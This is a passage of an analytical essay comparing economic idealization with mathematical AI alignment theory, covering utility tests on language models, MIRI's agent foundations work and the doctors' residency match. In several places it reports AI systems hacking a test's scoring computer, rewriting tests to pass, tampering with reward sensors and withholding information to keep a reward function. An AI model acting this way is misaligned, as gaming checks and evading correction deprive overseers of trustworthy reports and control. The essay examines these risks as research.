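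A forecaster also has to know which goal the system is pursuing. Suppose developers give many copies of a program a hacking test, and most of the copies break into the computer that scores the test to find out how the scoring works. This looks far more like pursuing a goal than like twitching. But someone who knew beforehand only that the copies maximized some utility function could not have predicted that most would target the scoring computer, or that some would leave it alone.

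### One agent and many consumers

The economists' problem arises when they add up demand across consumers. Each of Debreu's consumers obeys real restrictions, but most of these disappear from the total because people spend extra money differently. Total excess demand must still be continuous and obey Walras's law. Shah's construction leaves no restrictions even for a single agent, because a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour.

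Economists avoid the single-agent problem by fixing what a consumer cares about. Two years of data on bread and wine were enough to show that no single rational consumer could have made the purchases. But this conclusion assumes that a loaf is the same good to her in both years. If her tastes may change every year, anything she buys is rational. A utility function over complete histories is the extreme case, because no two occasions count as the same.

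In both economics and AI, researchers can make the theory testable again by collecting better data or restricting preferences. Economists who know each person's income can refute the hypothesis that a market consists of rational consumers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that stronger conclusions about AI systems usually require further assumptions, such as limits on the possible utility functions.

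Alexander Turner and colleagues published results of this kind in 2021. For example, suppose an agent can step into a dead end or into a hallway with three exits. It cares only about where it finishes, and we draw the utilities of the four end points independently from the same distribution. Each end point is equally likely to be the best, so the hallway is the better choice with probability 3/4, and most such agents would keep their options open. If utility can depend on the whole path, we can just as easily write a function that favours the dead end. The figure of 3/4 also depends on drawing the utilities at random, and developers don't choose what to reward that way. The result is evidence about a real system only if its training produces goals that resemble such a draw.

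### Tests on language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for consistent preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, showed a model two at a time, and asked which it preferred. They asked in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a formula in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

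P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, but allows some utilities to be noisier than others.

The test avoids the triviality problem because each outcome appears in many comparisons. There are 124,750 possible pairs, and the formula has only two numbers for each outcome, so the formula could easily have failed to fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that it fitted better in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the tickets, compared with a quarter if the answers were random. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the expected utility formula requires.

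However, the questions forced a choice, so the models could not express indecision like Clara's between her two jobs. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives 50 per cent, which the formula treats as indifference. The test therefore largely assumes completeness, the axiom Thornley disputes. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that adjusting external behaviour may not be enough to steer more autonomous systems. This would follow if models' stated preferences also govern their actions, but answers to paired questions can't establish that.

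*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists several other experiments in which language models behaved consistently with expected utility. In one, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a GPT model a series of budgets to divide between two goods and checked its choices for the kind of contradiction in the bread and wine data. The model's choices were more consistent than those of human subjects, but how consistent they were depended on the wording of the task.

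Hadfield and Koh nevertheless warn against treating AI agents as textbook economic agents. They cite Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), who tested leading models with questions about cultural values. The models' answers varied a great deal with the format of the questions, and were erratic when the models were told to answer from a particular cultural perspective.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B, C when we word the question one way, and C, B, A when we word it another. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so a separate utility function fits each wording perfectly. But we can't use either function to predict what the model will choose under a third wording. A forecaster needs the model's preferences to stay the same across situations, and a test that uses a single wording can't show that they do.

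### Where the consistency might come from

Language models may also give consistent answers because they have learned from text that describes consistent agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that the models' training text includes economics textbooks and articles. Ordinary writing may be enough to produce this consistency, since most people who write about money and health prefer more of both. A model that imitates them will rank many outcomes consistently without having goals of its own.

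Training on preference data is another possible source of consistent preferences. Ranking replies by a reward model's scores can't produce a cycle, so training a language model to earn high scores pushes it towards a consistent ranking, even if the labellers' own choices are cyclic. Researchers who find a utility function in the finished model may partly be finding a structure that its developers imposed. This matters because most of the papers that Smart and colleagues counted used preferences to represent values. The explanation is a conjecture, because reward models score replies, whereas *Utility Engineering* measured preferences over states of the world.

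Researchers could test these explanations by comparing models before and after preference training, or models trained with and without economics texts. They could also check whether a model's stated preferences predict its actions in long tasks that don't resemble a questionnaire. If the consistency comes from imitating textbook answers, it should weaken in those tasks, but if it comes from training on results, it should also appear in the model's actions.

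Older models could probably state preferences better than they could act on them. Hadfield and Koh report that GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a 2024 test of strategic economic reasoning, scored 33 per cent better than guessing. On a separate set of profit-maximization problems, almost all models barely beat guessing. Those models are out of date, and Hadfield and Koh caution that findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

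## Mathematical alignment theory and the charge of premature formalization, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 nobody could usefully question an AI system about its preferences. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, thought that mathematicians should start work on alignment anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, had come to believe that a machine much more intelligent than people would be dangerous by default. MIRI began to hold workshops on logic and self-reference in November 2012, and released a research agenda in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers on how an agent should make decisions, reason about mathematical facts it hasn't proved, model a world that it belongs to, plan its own improvement, accept correction, and learn what people value.

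### Why MIRI wanted theory first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. They chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered for safety in particular. They also wanted problems that people couldn't safely leave to an AI system, because programmers can't rely on a system to design its own safeguards if it has a reason to deceive them.

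Soares and Fallenstein described an experiment from 2002 to explain why testing would not be enough. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified a signal from nearby computers. A simulated board would never have produced this solution, because engineers would have simulated only the features they thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the designers of a very capable system need to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why this system solves it. They thought researchers could start on the first task, though the second has to wait until the system exists.

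Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model and wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because a move does not follow necessarily from the position in the way that each step of a calculation follows from the one before. In 1950 Shannon described how a program could search the tree of possible moves and replies and work back from the final positions. No computer can search the whole tree, but Deep Blue and its predecessors searched parts of it.

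Readers raised the main objection at once. In the comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong forum post that introduced the agenda, one doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before there were capable systems to study. Another pointed out that engineers who already knew the relevant physics still had to experiment to build longer bridges and larger aircraft. Soares agreed that theory needs experiments before and after it, but he thought the AI systems of the time were too unlike future ones to teach researchers much. He also wrote that the solution would take more than a bigger version of Cyc or deeper neural networks. Deeper networks have since achieved much more than this suggests. He allowed that people who kept adding components until a system seemed intelligent might succeed, but he expected the result to be unsafe.

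### Löb's theorem and the trustworthy successor

One of the agenda's problems illustrates this research. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and acts only when it has proved from a fixed set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It must decide whether to hand control to a faster program that uses the same rule and axioms. The faster program will find proofs that the first one can't, so the first can't check every future action in advance. It has to reason in general terms that its successor will open a gate only if T proves that this is safe, and that it will therefore be safe.

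The last step relies on the principle that whatever T proves is true. Suppose that T includes basic arithmetic, which is enough to express statements about proofs, and let □P stand for "T proves P". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if □P, then P" only when it can already prove P.

*Löb's theorem.* If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

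1. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom.
2. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove P.
3. But the enlarged theory is inconsistent only if T proves P, so it has just proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Therefore T proves P.

The dam program can therefore prove "if T proves that opening gate 7 tonight is safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that opening gate 7 tonight is safe. It can trust its successor only about actions it could have approved itself, which removes the reason for having a faster one. If T proved the principle for every sentence, T would prove every sentence, including that it is safe to open all the gates at once.

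The program could use a stronger theory, T₁, which consists of T and the principle that whatever T proves is true. It could then trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. Strengthening T₁ in the same way gives T₂, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten such handovers the last program uses T and can't approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They described several partial solutions, but none met all their requirements.

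The obstacle depends on the idealization that the agent acts only on proof. People hand over dams to their successors without proving anything, and an engineer whose program acts on estimates never meets the obstacle in this form. The frame problem is similar in this respect, and it also has a wider question behind it. For the obstacle, the wider question is how someone who builds a system that reasons better than she does can have good grounds to trust it, given that she can't check each of its conclusions herself.

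### What logical induction fixed

The obvious way to relax the idealization is to replace proof with probability, but ordinary probability theory requires an agent to assign probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. If Anna hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π, she may sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, but the theory requires her to give the right digit 1 and the others 0.

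In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", the study of how to reason about mathematical facts before working them out. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published the result in September as "Logical Induction". The paper describes a market in mathematical sentences. Each day an algorithm sets prices between $0 and $1, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Meanwhile, a prover slowly and steadily publishes theorems. A trader is any program that decides reasonably quickly what to buy and sell. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

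For example, suppose the algorithm keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for digits further and further along in π. A trader who sells one share a day receives 15 cents each time and, if the digits behave as they seem to, pays out a dollar one time in ten. She gains 5 cents a day on average, so her total profit grows without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. This coherence argument takes account of limited computing power, because it requires the algorithm to withstand only traders who can find its mistakes quickly.

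Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and described one. They also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs. If it supposes that it will later price a sentence above 90 cents, its price today under that supposition is about 90 cents or more. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it restricts what an agent can prove about itself, not what the agent can expect.

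But the algorithm is far too slow to run on any real problem. Its guarantees concern the long run, so its prices can be badly wrong for any finite length of time. It also forms beliefs without choosing actions, and it trusts later versions of itself, whereas the dam program has to decide about a successor that may have a different design. Logical induction thus no longer assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, but it still assumes that the agent has almost unlimited time.

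### "Embedded Agency"

In "Embedded Agency" (2018), Demski and Garrabrant attacked a more basic idealization, which their field had inherited from decision theory and AI. Most mathematical models put the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game who can't be harmed by anything in it. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and other things in the world can copy, predict or change the system.

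The best-known model of the first kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Because it needs infinite computing power, AIXI is not one of the programs it considers, so none of its hypotheses includes its own computer as an object that a falling anvil could crush. Soares and Fallenstein had already listed this as an open problem in 2014.

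An agent that is part of its world can also draw strange conclusions about itself. Suppose a program can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. It has access to its own code, which searches for a proof of what each choice would pay and then makes the better choice. Consider the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get nothing". If the program proves this sentence, it will take the 5. The second half is then true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. A program that acts on the first such comparison it finds may therefore take the 5.

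Demski and Garrabrant presented these problems mainly as confusions to clear up, and did not solve them. But they identified the weakest assumption in their own field's models, as Scarf and Debreu did in general equilibrium theory.

### Dewey's assessment

The best-documented criticism came from Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In 2017 he explained why he had strong reservations about this part of MIRI's research. He agreed with MIRI that theories such as AIXI are unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes in advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted that better theories of the same kind would help.

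Dewey's main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for some part of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or repair a fault in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest existing example of what MIRI wanted, and nobody had applied it in this way. He also thought engineers might be unable to approximate such a theory without losing the properties that made it attractive. He noted that describing a neural network as an approximation to an ideal reasoner may not help anyone understand how the network fails.

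Dewey added that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviewers mostly saw little potential for the papers to reduce the risks from AI. Dewey treated this evidence carefully because he knew that experts can overlook good work. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a real advance in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up.

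Finally, he thought training systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback, was more promising. Taking everything else into account, he gave MIRI's research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to align advanced AI if it matured and little other alignment research was done. Considering the alternatives lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent. He still wanted someone to fund the research, because few others would do it and even a 10 per cent chance was valuable.

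Soares answered that he did not expect anyone to prove an AI system safe or free of bugs. He worried about early design decisions that are hard to reverse. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which has caused security holes in programs ever since. The example shows that a small choice in a basic design can matter for decades, but not that a mathematical theory of ideal text would have led to a better choice, which is what Dewey doubted.

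### Mistaking formality for understanding

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, made a more sympathetic criticism in 2021. He described how a researcher who has argued in words for months without results turns to equations because they feel like real work. The researcher hastily defines, say, what it means to have a goal, and then studies the definition. The resulting theorems may be correct, but nobody has checked whether the definition captures the original idea. Shimi admitted that he had done this himself with a definition of goal-directed behaviour, until a colleague pointed it out.

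Shimi also warned against judging such work by mathematicians' standards. Mathematicians prize elegance and generality, but an elegant definition that loses an important feature of goals is worse than a clumsy one that keeps it. Debreu had described the same pressure towards generality in economics. Shimi proposed testing each definition against the uses people have for the idea. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this takes at least three uses, as different from one another as possible, much as a surveyor needs several bearings to locate a point.

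Shimi encouraged people trained in philosophy to try more formal work. One reader defended even premature formal definitions, because trying to write an idea down exactly is the best way to discover that one doesn't yet understand it. Shimi largely agreed. McDermott's four axioms about a gun are a good example, since nobody had noticed the fault in the logics until he and Hanks wrote out a particular case.

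### The comparison with Cyc

A practitioner who had worked in and around machine learning since the 1990s compared MIRI's papers of the 2010s directly to logicist AI, writing on LessWrong that they had a "Cyc smell". The phrase meant that MIRI assumed intelligence was mostly legible, so that people could find its clean logical core and treat the rest as detail. According to the practitioner, researchers who work on sound and images learn early that this is wrong, because their inputs are huge arrays of numbers and the programs that interpret them are no easier to read.

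Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc and similar projects for many years, and that his own approach relied on probability. This reader wrote that hoping for an elegant mathematical theory of intelligence might be a mistake, but not the same one. The practitioner, who had mostly read the papers' abstracts, accepted the correction and gave MIRI credit for proving that some approaches could never work.

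The correction is right about the history. Lenat's team tried to write down what people know, whereas MIRI's researchers wanted to define what it means to reason well, whatever one knows. MIRI therefore avoided Cyc's most damaging difficulty, the endless supply of facts and exceptions. But the comparison still holds in part, because both groups expected that people would be able to read and understand the important parts of an intelligent machine. The developers of language models succeeded without that ability.

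### The 2025 exchange about experiments

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) defended the field's lack of experiments. Altair wrote that being asked which experiments he planned felt like being asked why he hadn't soldered a prototype. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and existing models don't behave in the way he is trying to explain. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents, from their own lives and from one another, but don't yet understand it. He cites the theory of computation as a precedent, because Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what machines can compute, without experiments and before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

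In the longest reply under *Agent foundations*, an anonymous critic called this a selection effect, because people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be exceptional in having such a neat definition. The critic pointed out that Altair does have agents to study, namely people and current AI models. If his theory doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to think it will apply to the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as untidy. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, whose critics complain that it concerns energies far beyond the reach of any experiment.

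Altair answered that he had meant only that he doesn't run programs to test his ideas. He constantly asks himself whether his assumptions match reality, and he intends to produce a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems. After a little over three years he doesn't have one, and he would not be surprised to need several more. This is a reasonable answer for one researcher, but it gives no criterion for deciding that the approach has failed.

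Turing is also a less helpful precedent than he seems. He based his definition of computability on what a human clerk does with pencil, paper and a list of rules, so he had examples of what he was defining. Within about a year, mathematicians had two other definitions that looked quite different from his but turned out to be equivalent. This agreement was good evidence that they had found the right concept, even though there were no machines yet to test it on. Researchers in agent foundations could look for the same kind of evidence, but the several definitions of an agent they have proposed so far show no comparable agreement.

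### Soares's defence of unlimited computing

The fullest defence of the idealizations, Soares's *MIRI's Approach* (2015), is older than most of these criticisms. Soares explained that he and his colleagues chose problems by asking what they would still be unable to do if the task were much easier. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. If a supervisor scored each action, the method would be clear in principle. The computer could try every program as a hypothesis about where the scores come from, discard those that don't fit, and take the actions the rest predict will score best.

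But diamond isn't a score, and a computer rewarded according to a diamond sensor will do best by tampering with the sensor. Instead, the computer has to identify the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep identifying them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program even with unlimited computing power, and Soares inferred that some basic concept was missing.

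The assumption of unlimited computing therefore serves a different purpose from the frictionless plane. Soares ignored the limits of computers to find out which difficulties would remain without them. He didn't mean anyone to run the resulting algorithm, just as nobody searches the whole tree of chess moves. His other example was Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on an axiomatic basis in 1933 after centuries of paradoxes. Kolmogorov's axioms help engineers even though they never build a perfect reasoner.

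One reader objected that assuming unlimited computing power could direct researchers to the wrong difficulties. A computer with unlimited power can replace all its rough models of the world with a single exact model of every particle, and must then find the diamond in it. A real system will always have several models, rough ones for most purposes and detailed ones where precision is worth the extra computation. Its builders have to make these models agree about what diamond is, and they might learn how by experimenting. Soares had answered a similar objection by saying that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because a program can leave it unused. This is true of the program, but it doesn't address the reader's concern about which difficulties researchers would choose to study.

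Soares also gave an example from AI's history. Builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said that the world is too complicated for exact methods and that they would always need ad hoc rules. They would have been wrong, because Pearl and others then showed how to reason with probabilities, which replaced a whole class of such rules. A critic replied that Bayesian networks had displaced expert systems, but only in a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. The critic added that in speech and vision, hand-built rules lasted until neural networks replaced them, though nobody fully understood how those networks worked.

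### Ngo's retrospective

Richard Ngo, who had examined the coherence arguments in 2019, defended agent foundations in a history of the field published on LessWrong in August 2026. He argued that sciences advance by finding new concepts, and that alignment researchers had largely stopped looking for them. In his view, most now work as engineers who improve existing systems step by step, and only agent foundations consistently aims at the kind of understanding Newton and Darwin achieved.

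Ngo put much of the blame on funders who deferred to established institutions. By his count, in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups, and $30 million to OpenAI. He thought it perverse to judge alignment theory by its support among machine learning researchers, most of whom did not yet take advanced AI seriously. He also accused those researchers of premature formalization. Until recently, he wrote, almost all theoretical work on reinforcement learning dealt with unrealistically simple cases in which a program can list every situation in a table, because people could prove theorems about them.

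Mathematical theorists came to control appointments and training in the leading economics departments, but alignment theorists got less than a tenth of the largest funder's grant money, so they can hardly have driven out experimental work. Ngo believes that experimental work drove out good theory, but that depends on how much the theorists would have achieved with more money. MIRI itself moved away from mathematical theory. It announced in 2016 that it would spend about half its time on machine learning, and in 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication.

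Ngo disclosed that he now works in agent foundations, a field he had dismissed during his first five years in AI safety. He had once criticized people for reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics, and the anonymous critic quoted that remark against Altair. In 2026 a reader raised a similar objection with Ngo, that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. He replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. He is right that a subject can look hopelessly messy until someone understands it, but subjects that really are messy look the same, so his reply gives no reason to expect success here.

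A more damaging comment came from someone who had worked on agent foundations from the beginning and had the idea for one of its best-known results. In that result, two programs that can read each other's code must each decide whether to cooperate, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem resolves the apparent deadlock. If the statement "both cooperate" is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem this makes it provable.

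This contributor wrote that agent foundations has little to do with aligning the AI systems now in development. The contributor called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserves money and prestige. The statement carries some weight because it goes against the contributor's own interest, but other early contributors, including Soares, took the opposite view.

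### Did anyone relax the assumptions?

Economists, logicists and alignment theorists all defended false assumptions as idealizations, so we can ask how far each group went on to remove them.

Friedman's version of the defence did not commit economists to removing assumptions, since it required only good predictions. Other economists did remove them, often with important results. In 1975 Oliver Hart dropped the assumption of a market for every contingency and showed that the first welfare theorem then fails. If some markets are missing, opening one more can leave everyone worse off. Akerlof's model of used cars and Dixit and Stiglitz's model of firms each dropped another assumption. These results came about twenty years after the existence proof, and economists still have no general theory of how prices reach equilibrium.

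McCarthy accepted idealization when he answered McDermott's six defences of logicism. The logicists were good at relaxing assumptions that they could state in their own notation. They allowed a reasoner to withdraw conclusions, and later added actions that overlap or have uncertain results. But they still needed a person to select the relevant facts and list everything that could change them. Programs that learn from data now do much of that work, and their designers abandoned the logicist framework to build them.

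Alignment theorists began to relax their assumptions sooner than the economists or the logicists did. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda already treated the assumption that an agent is outside its world as a problem, and logical induction appeared less than two years later. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. But the new theories still describe reasoners that nobody can build. Hart's result applies to real markets, and Reiter's axioms can be used to run a program in a warehouse, whereas no engineer has yet used a logical inductor to make an AI system safer.

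Soares could reply that he never meant his idealization as a first draft of a working system. The right test would then be whether the difficulties he and his colleagues found in the ideal case also arise in real systems. The Löbian obstacle has not arisen, because no advanced system needs a proof before it acts. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein also warned that an agent that maximizes a reward based on its observations is likely to seize control of what it observes instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and this warning has held up better. Language models trained to write code that passes tests have sometimes rewritten the tests. This is evidence that thinking about an ideal agent can reveal a real danger. However, Soares and Fallenstein reached the warning through an informal argument about what such an agent would want, without relying on any of the theorems.

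## Where the comparison fails: describing an economy and designing an AI

Economists can't redesign shoppers who don't maximize expected utility, so they can only correct the theory. An engineer can change a program that doesn't maximize it. Alignment theorists can therefore answer the objection that their assumptions are false in a way that economists couldn't, by building a system for which the assumptions are true.

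Logicists had the same freedom, since they could write a program that derives its actions from axioms and so fits their theory perfectly. But Cyc, which reasoned from millions of explicit statements, still lacked the common sense its builders wanted. Making a machine fit a theory is only useful if the machine then does its job well enough that people don't choose another machine. Deductive programs met this standard for checking chip designs but not for handling everyday situations.

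Developers of language models have less control than the logicists did. They choose the training text and the rules for scoring a model's answers, but training sets hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody chooses individually. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write code with security holes. Afterwards, the model suggested that a user with marriage problems try hiring an assassin, which it had not done before. We therefore have to test experimentally whether a trained model satisfies a theory's assumptions, as we do with shoppers.

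Developers still have an advantage over economists, because they can run the same model many times and retrain it if they dislike the results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to signing an incomplete contract and expecting to renegotiate it later. But they warn that a system that predicts a change to its reward function may withhold information to keep the old one.

### The doctors' match

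Economists have also designed working rules for auctions, school places, organ exchange and similar allocations, in a branch of economics called market design. One of its best-documented projects is the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals.

By the 1940s, hospitals were competing for medical students by hiring them two years before they graduated. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other, but then both sent in ranked lists, and an algorithm assigned the jobs. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, recounts that the profession abandoned its first algorithm after a brief trial and adopted a better one in 1951. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the theory of such algorithms only in 1962. In their version, which economists call deferred acceptance, the students apply:

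1. Each student applies to the first hospital on her list.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next hospital on her list, and the hospitals choose again from the applicants they were keeping and the new ones.
4. When nobody has any more applications to make, the provisional places become final.

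The result is stable, which means no student and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have. If Anna prefers City Hospital to the job she got, she must have applied there earlier, and City rejected her for people it liked better. Students also can't gain by ranking hospitals dishonestly. Anna risks nothing by trying City first, because if it rejects her, her chances at the next hospital are as good as if she had started there.

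In the original system, the hospitals made the offers. Suppose Anna prefers City and Ben prefers Lakeside, while City prefers Ben and Lakeside prefers Anna. If the students apply, both students get their first choice, and if the hospitals make offers, both hospitals get theirs. Both results are stable. In the mid-1990s, students' organizations complained that the system favoured hospitals, and in 1995 the clearinghouse's board hired the economist Alvin Roth to design a new algorithm.

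Roth found that none of the positive theorems applied to the real match. Some applicants were couples who wanted two jobs in the same city, and some jobs depended on others. With couples, there may be no stable result. Suppose two hospitals, City and Lakeside, each have one place. Anna and Ben are a couple who will accept only a job for her at City and one for him at Lakeside. Clara would take either job but prefers City. City prefers Anna to Clara, and Lakeside prefers Clara to Ben.

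- If the couple get both jobs, Clara has none, and Lakeside would rather have her than Ben.
- If Clara is at Lakeside, City is empty, and she would rather be there.
- If Clara is at City, Lakeside is empty. City would rather have Anna, and Lakeside would take Ben, so the couple can get both jobs again.

Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, describe an algorithm that adds applicants one at a time and repairs each instability as it arises. The algorithm could loop, and no theorem established how often it would, so they ran it on preference lists from past years. It always found a stable result. Changing the order in which it processed applicants affected only about one assignment in 10,000, but the algorithm looped least when couples came last, so they adopted that order.

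They also compared the new algorithm with the old one, in which hospitals made most of the offers.

| Year | Applicants | Applicants in couples | Assigned differently by the new algorithm | Of these, better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 694 | 20 | 12 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 854 | 16 | 16 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 892 | 20 | 11 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 998 | 14 | 14 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 1,008 | 21 | 12 |

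In a market without couples or other complications, all 91 of the affected applicants would have been better off. In the real market, 26 of them were worse off, so the theorem's conclusion was false there, but only for about one applicant in 4,000.

The small differences could have been misleading, because if students had already learned to game the old system, the lists they submitted might have hidden how much the choice of algorithm mattered. Roth and Peranson tested this on artificial markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When each of 1,000 applicants could interview for every job, over 90 per cent of them got different jobs depending on which side made the offers. When applicants had 15 interviews each in a market of more than 10,000 jobs, fewer than 0.1 per cent did. Real applicants have time for only a few interviews, which explains the small numbers in the table.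 Theorists later proved results of this kind, having learned from the simulations which theorems to look for.

Roth compares the simple theory to a model of a suspension bridge in which gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. Engineers start from this model and then use experiments and computation to account for wind, water and soil. The clearinghouse first used the new algorithm in 1998. It offered 37,425 first-year positions in 2023, according to *Natural interviewing equilibria in matching settings*.

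The theory had also identified stability as the property to aim for, and independent evidence supported this. Regional markets for new doctors in Britain tried eight algorithms. Both of the stable ones lasted, while four of the six unstable ones failed. The regions differed in other ways too, so Roth and John Kagel compared two of the algorithms in a laboratory. Players could make early deals at a cost or wait for the algorithm. They gradually made fewer early deals with the stable algorithm from Edinburgh, but not with the unstable one from Newcastle.

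This is strong evidence that a theory with false assumptions can guide a successful design. But Roth and Peranson could use five years of real lists to measure how much the false assumptions mattered, before any doctor's job depended on the answer. Alignment theorists have no such records for systems more capable than any that exist. Economists have also done worse when they controlled only part of a system. They helped design parts of California's electricity market, but regulators still fixed the price consumers paid. Wholesale prices then rose far above that price and brought utility companies to the verge of bankruptcy.

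### When honesty pays and people don't believe it

The designers of the residency match could choose its rules but not the people who used it. For *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 medical students who had just submitted their real lists. The students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, knowing that the same algorithm would assign them to one and that each programme paid a different amount. Their best strategy was simply to list the programmes in order of payment, but 23 per cent submitted some other list.

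In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found similar mistakes in Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes. Some programmes offered places both with and without funding, and the funding had no conditions. Of the 704 lists that could reveal a mistake, 137 (19.5 per cent) ranked a place without funding above the same place with it, or left out the funded place. This count excludes applicants who misreported only in less obvious ways.

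*The mechanism is truthful, why aren't you?* (2017), a review of evidence from several countries, links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to expecting stronger competition. In *Misunderstanding the Match* (2020), Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 140 students at one medical school, and 63 per cent said that how competitive they thought they were would affect their lists at least moderately. Many such mistakes are harmless. If City would have rejected Ben anyway, he loses nothing by leaving it off his list. But in laboratory data that Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed, misreporting was associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings.

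The theorem correctly shows that honesty is the best strategy, but people don't always choose the best strategy. The clearinghouse depends on students understanding that honesty is in their interest, whereas a developer can reward a model for honest answers until it gives them, whether or not it understands why.

Researchers are starting to apply the economics of incentives in this way. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund launched in 2025, lists economic theory and game theory among the areas it supports. It asks for incentives and rules that lead AI agents with their own aims to behave well together. This is economics used for design, and it has little to do with proving that an economy has an equilibrium.

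For example, suppose a program scores 1 for an answer that looks right and 0 for admitting that it doesn't know. A checker examines one answer in ten and subtracts 20 points for each error it finds, instead of adding 1. If the program has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p + (1 − p)(0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20) = 2.1p − 1.1.

This is positive only if p is above about 0.52, so the program does best to answer "I don't know" whenever p is lower. With no penalty, it would always do best to guess.

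The calculation assumes that the program can estimate p and that the checker finds every error in the answers it examines. If the checker misses some kinds of error, training will favour those kinds. A trained model may exploit this flaw more thoroughly than its designers expected, whereas medical students fail to benefit from a good incentive because they misunderstand it.

### Theories that become truer with use

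Sociologists call it performativity when people's use of a theory changes the thing it describes. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied an example in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), their history of the Chicago options exchange. The exchange opened in 1973, the year Black and Scholes published their option-pricing formula.

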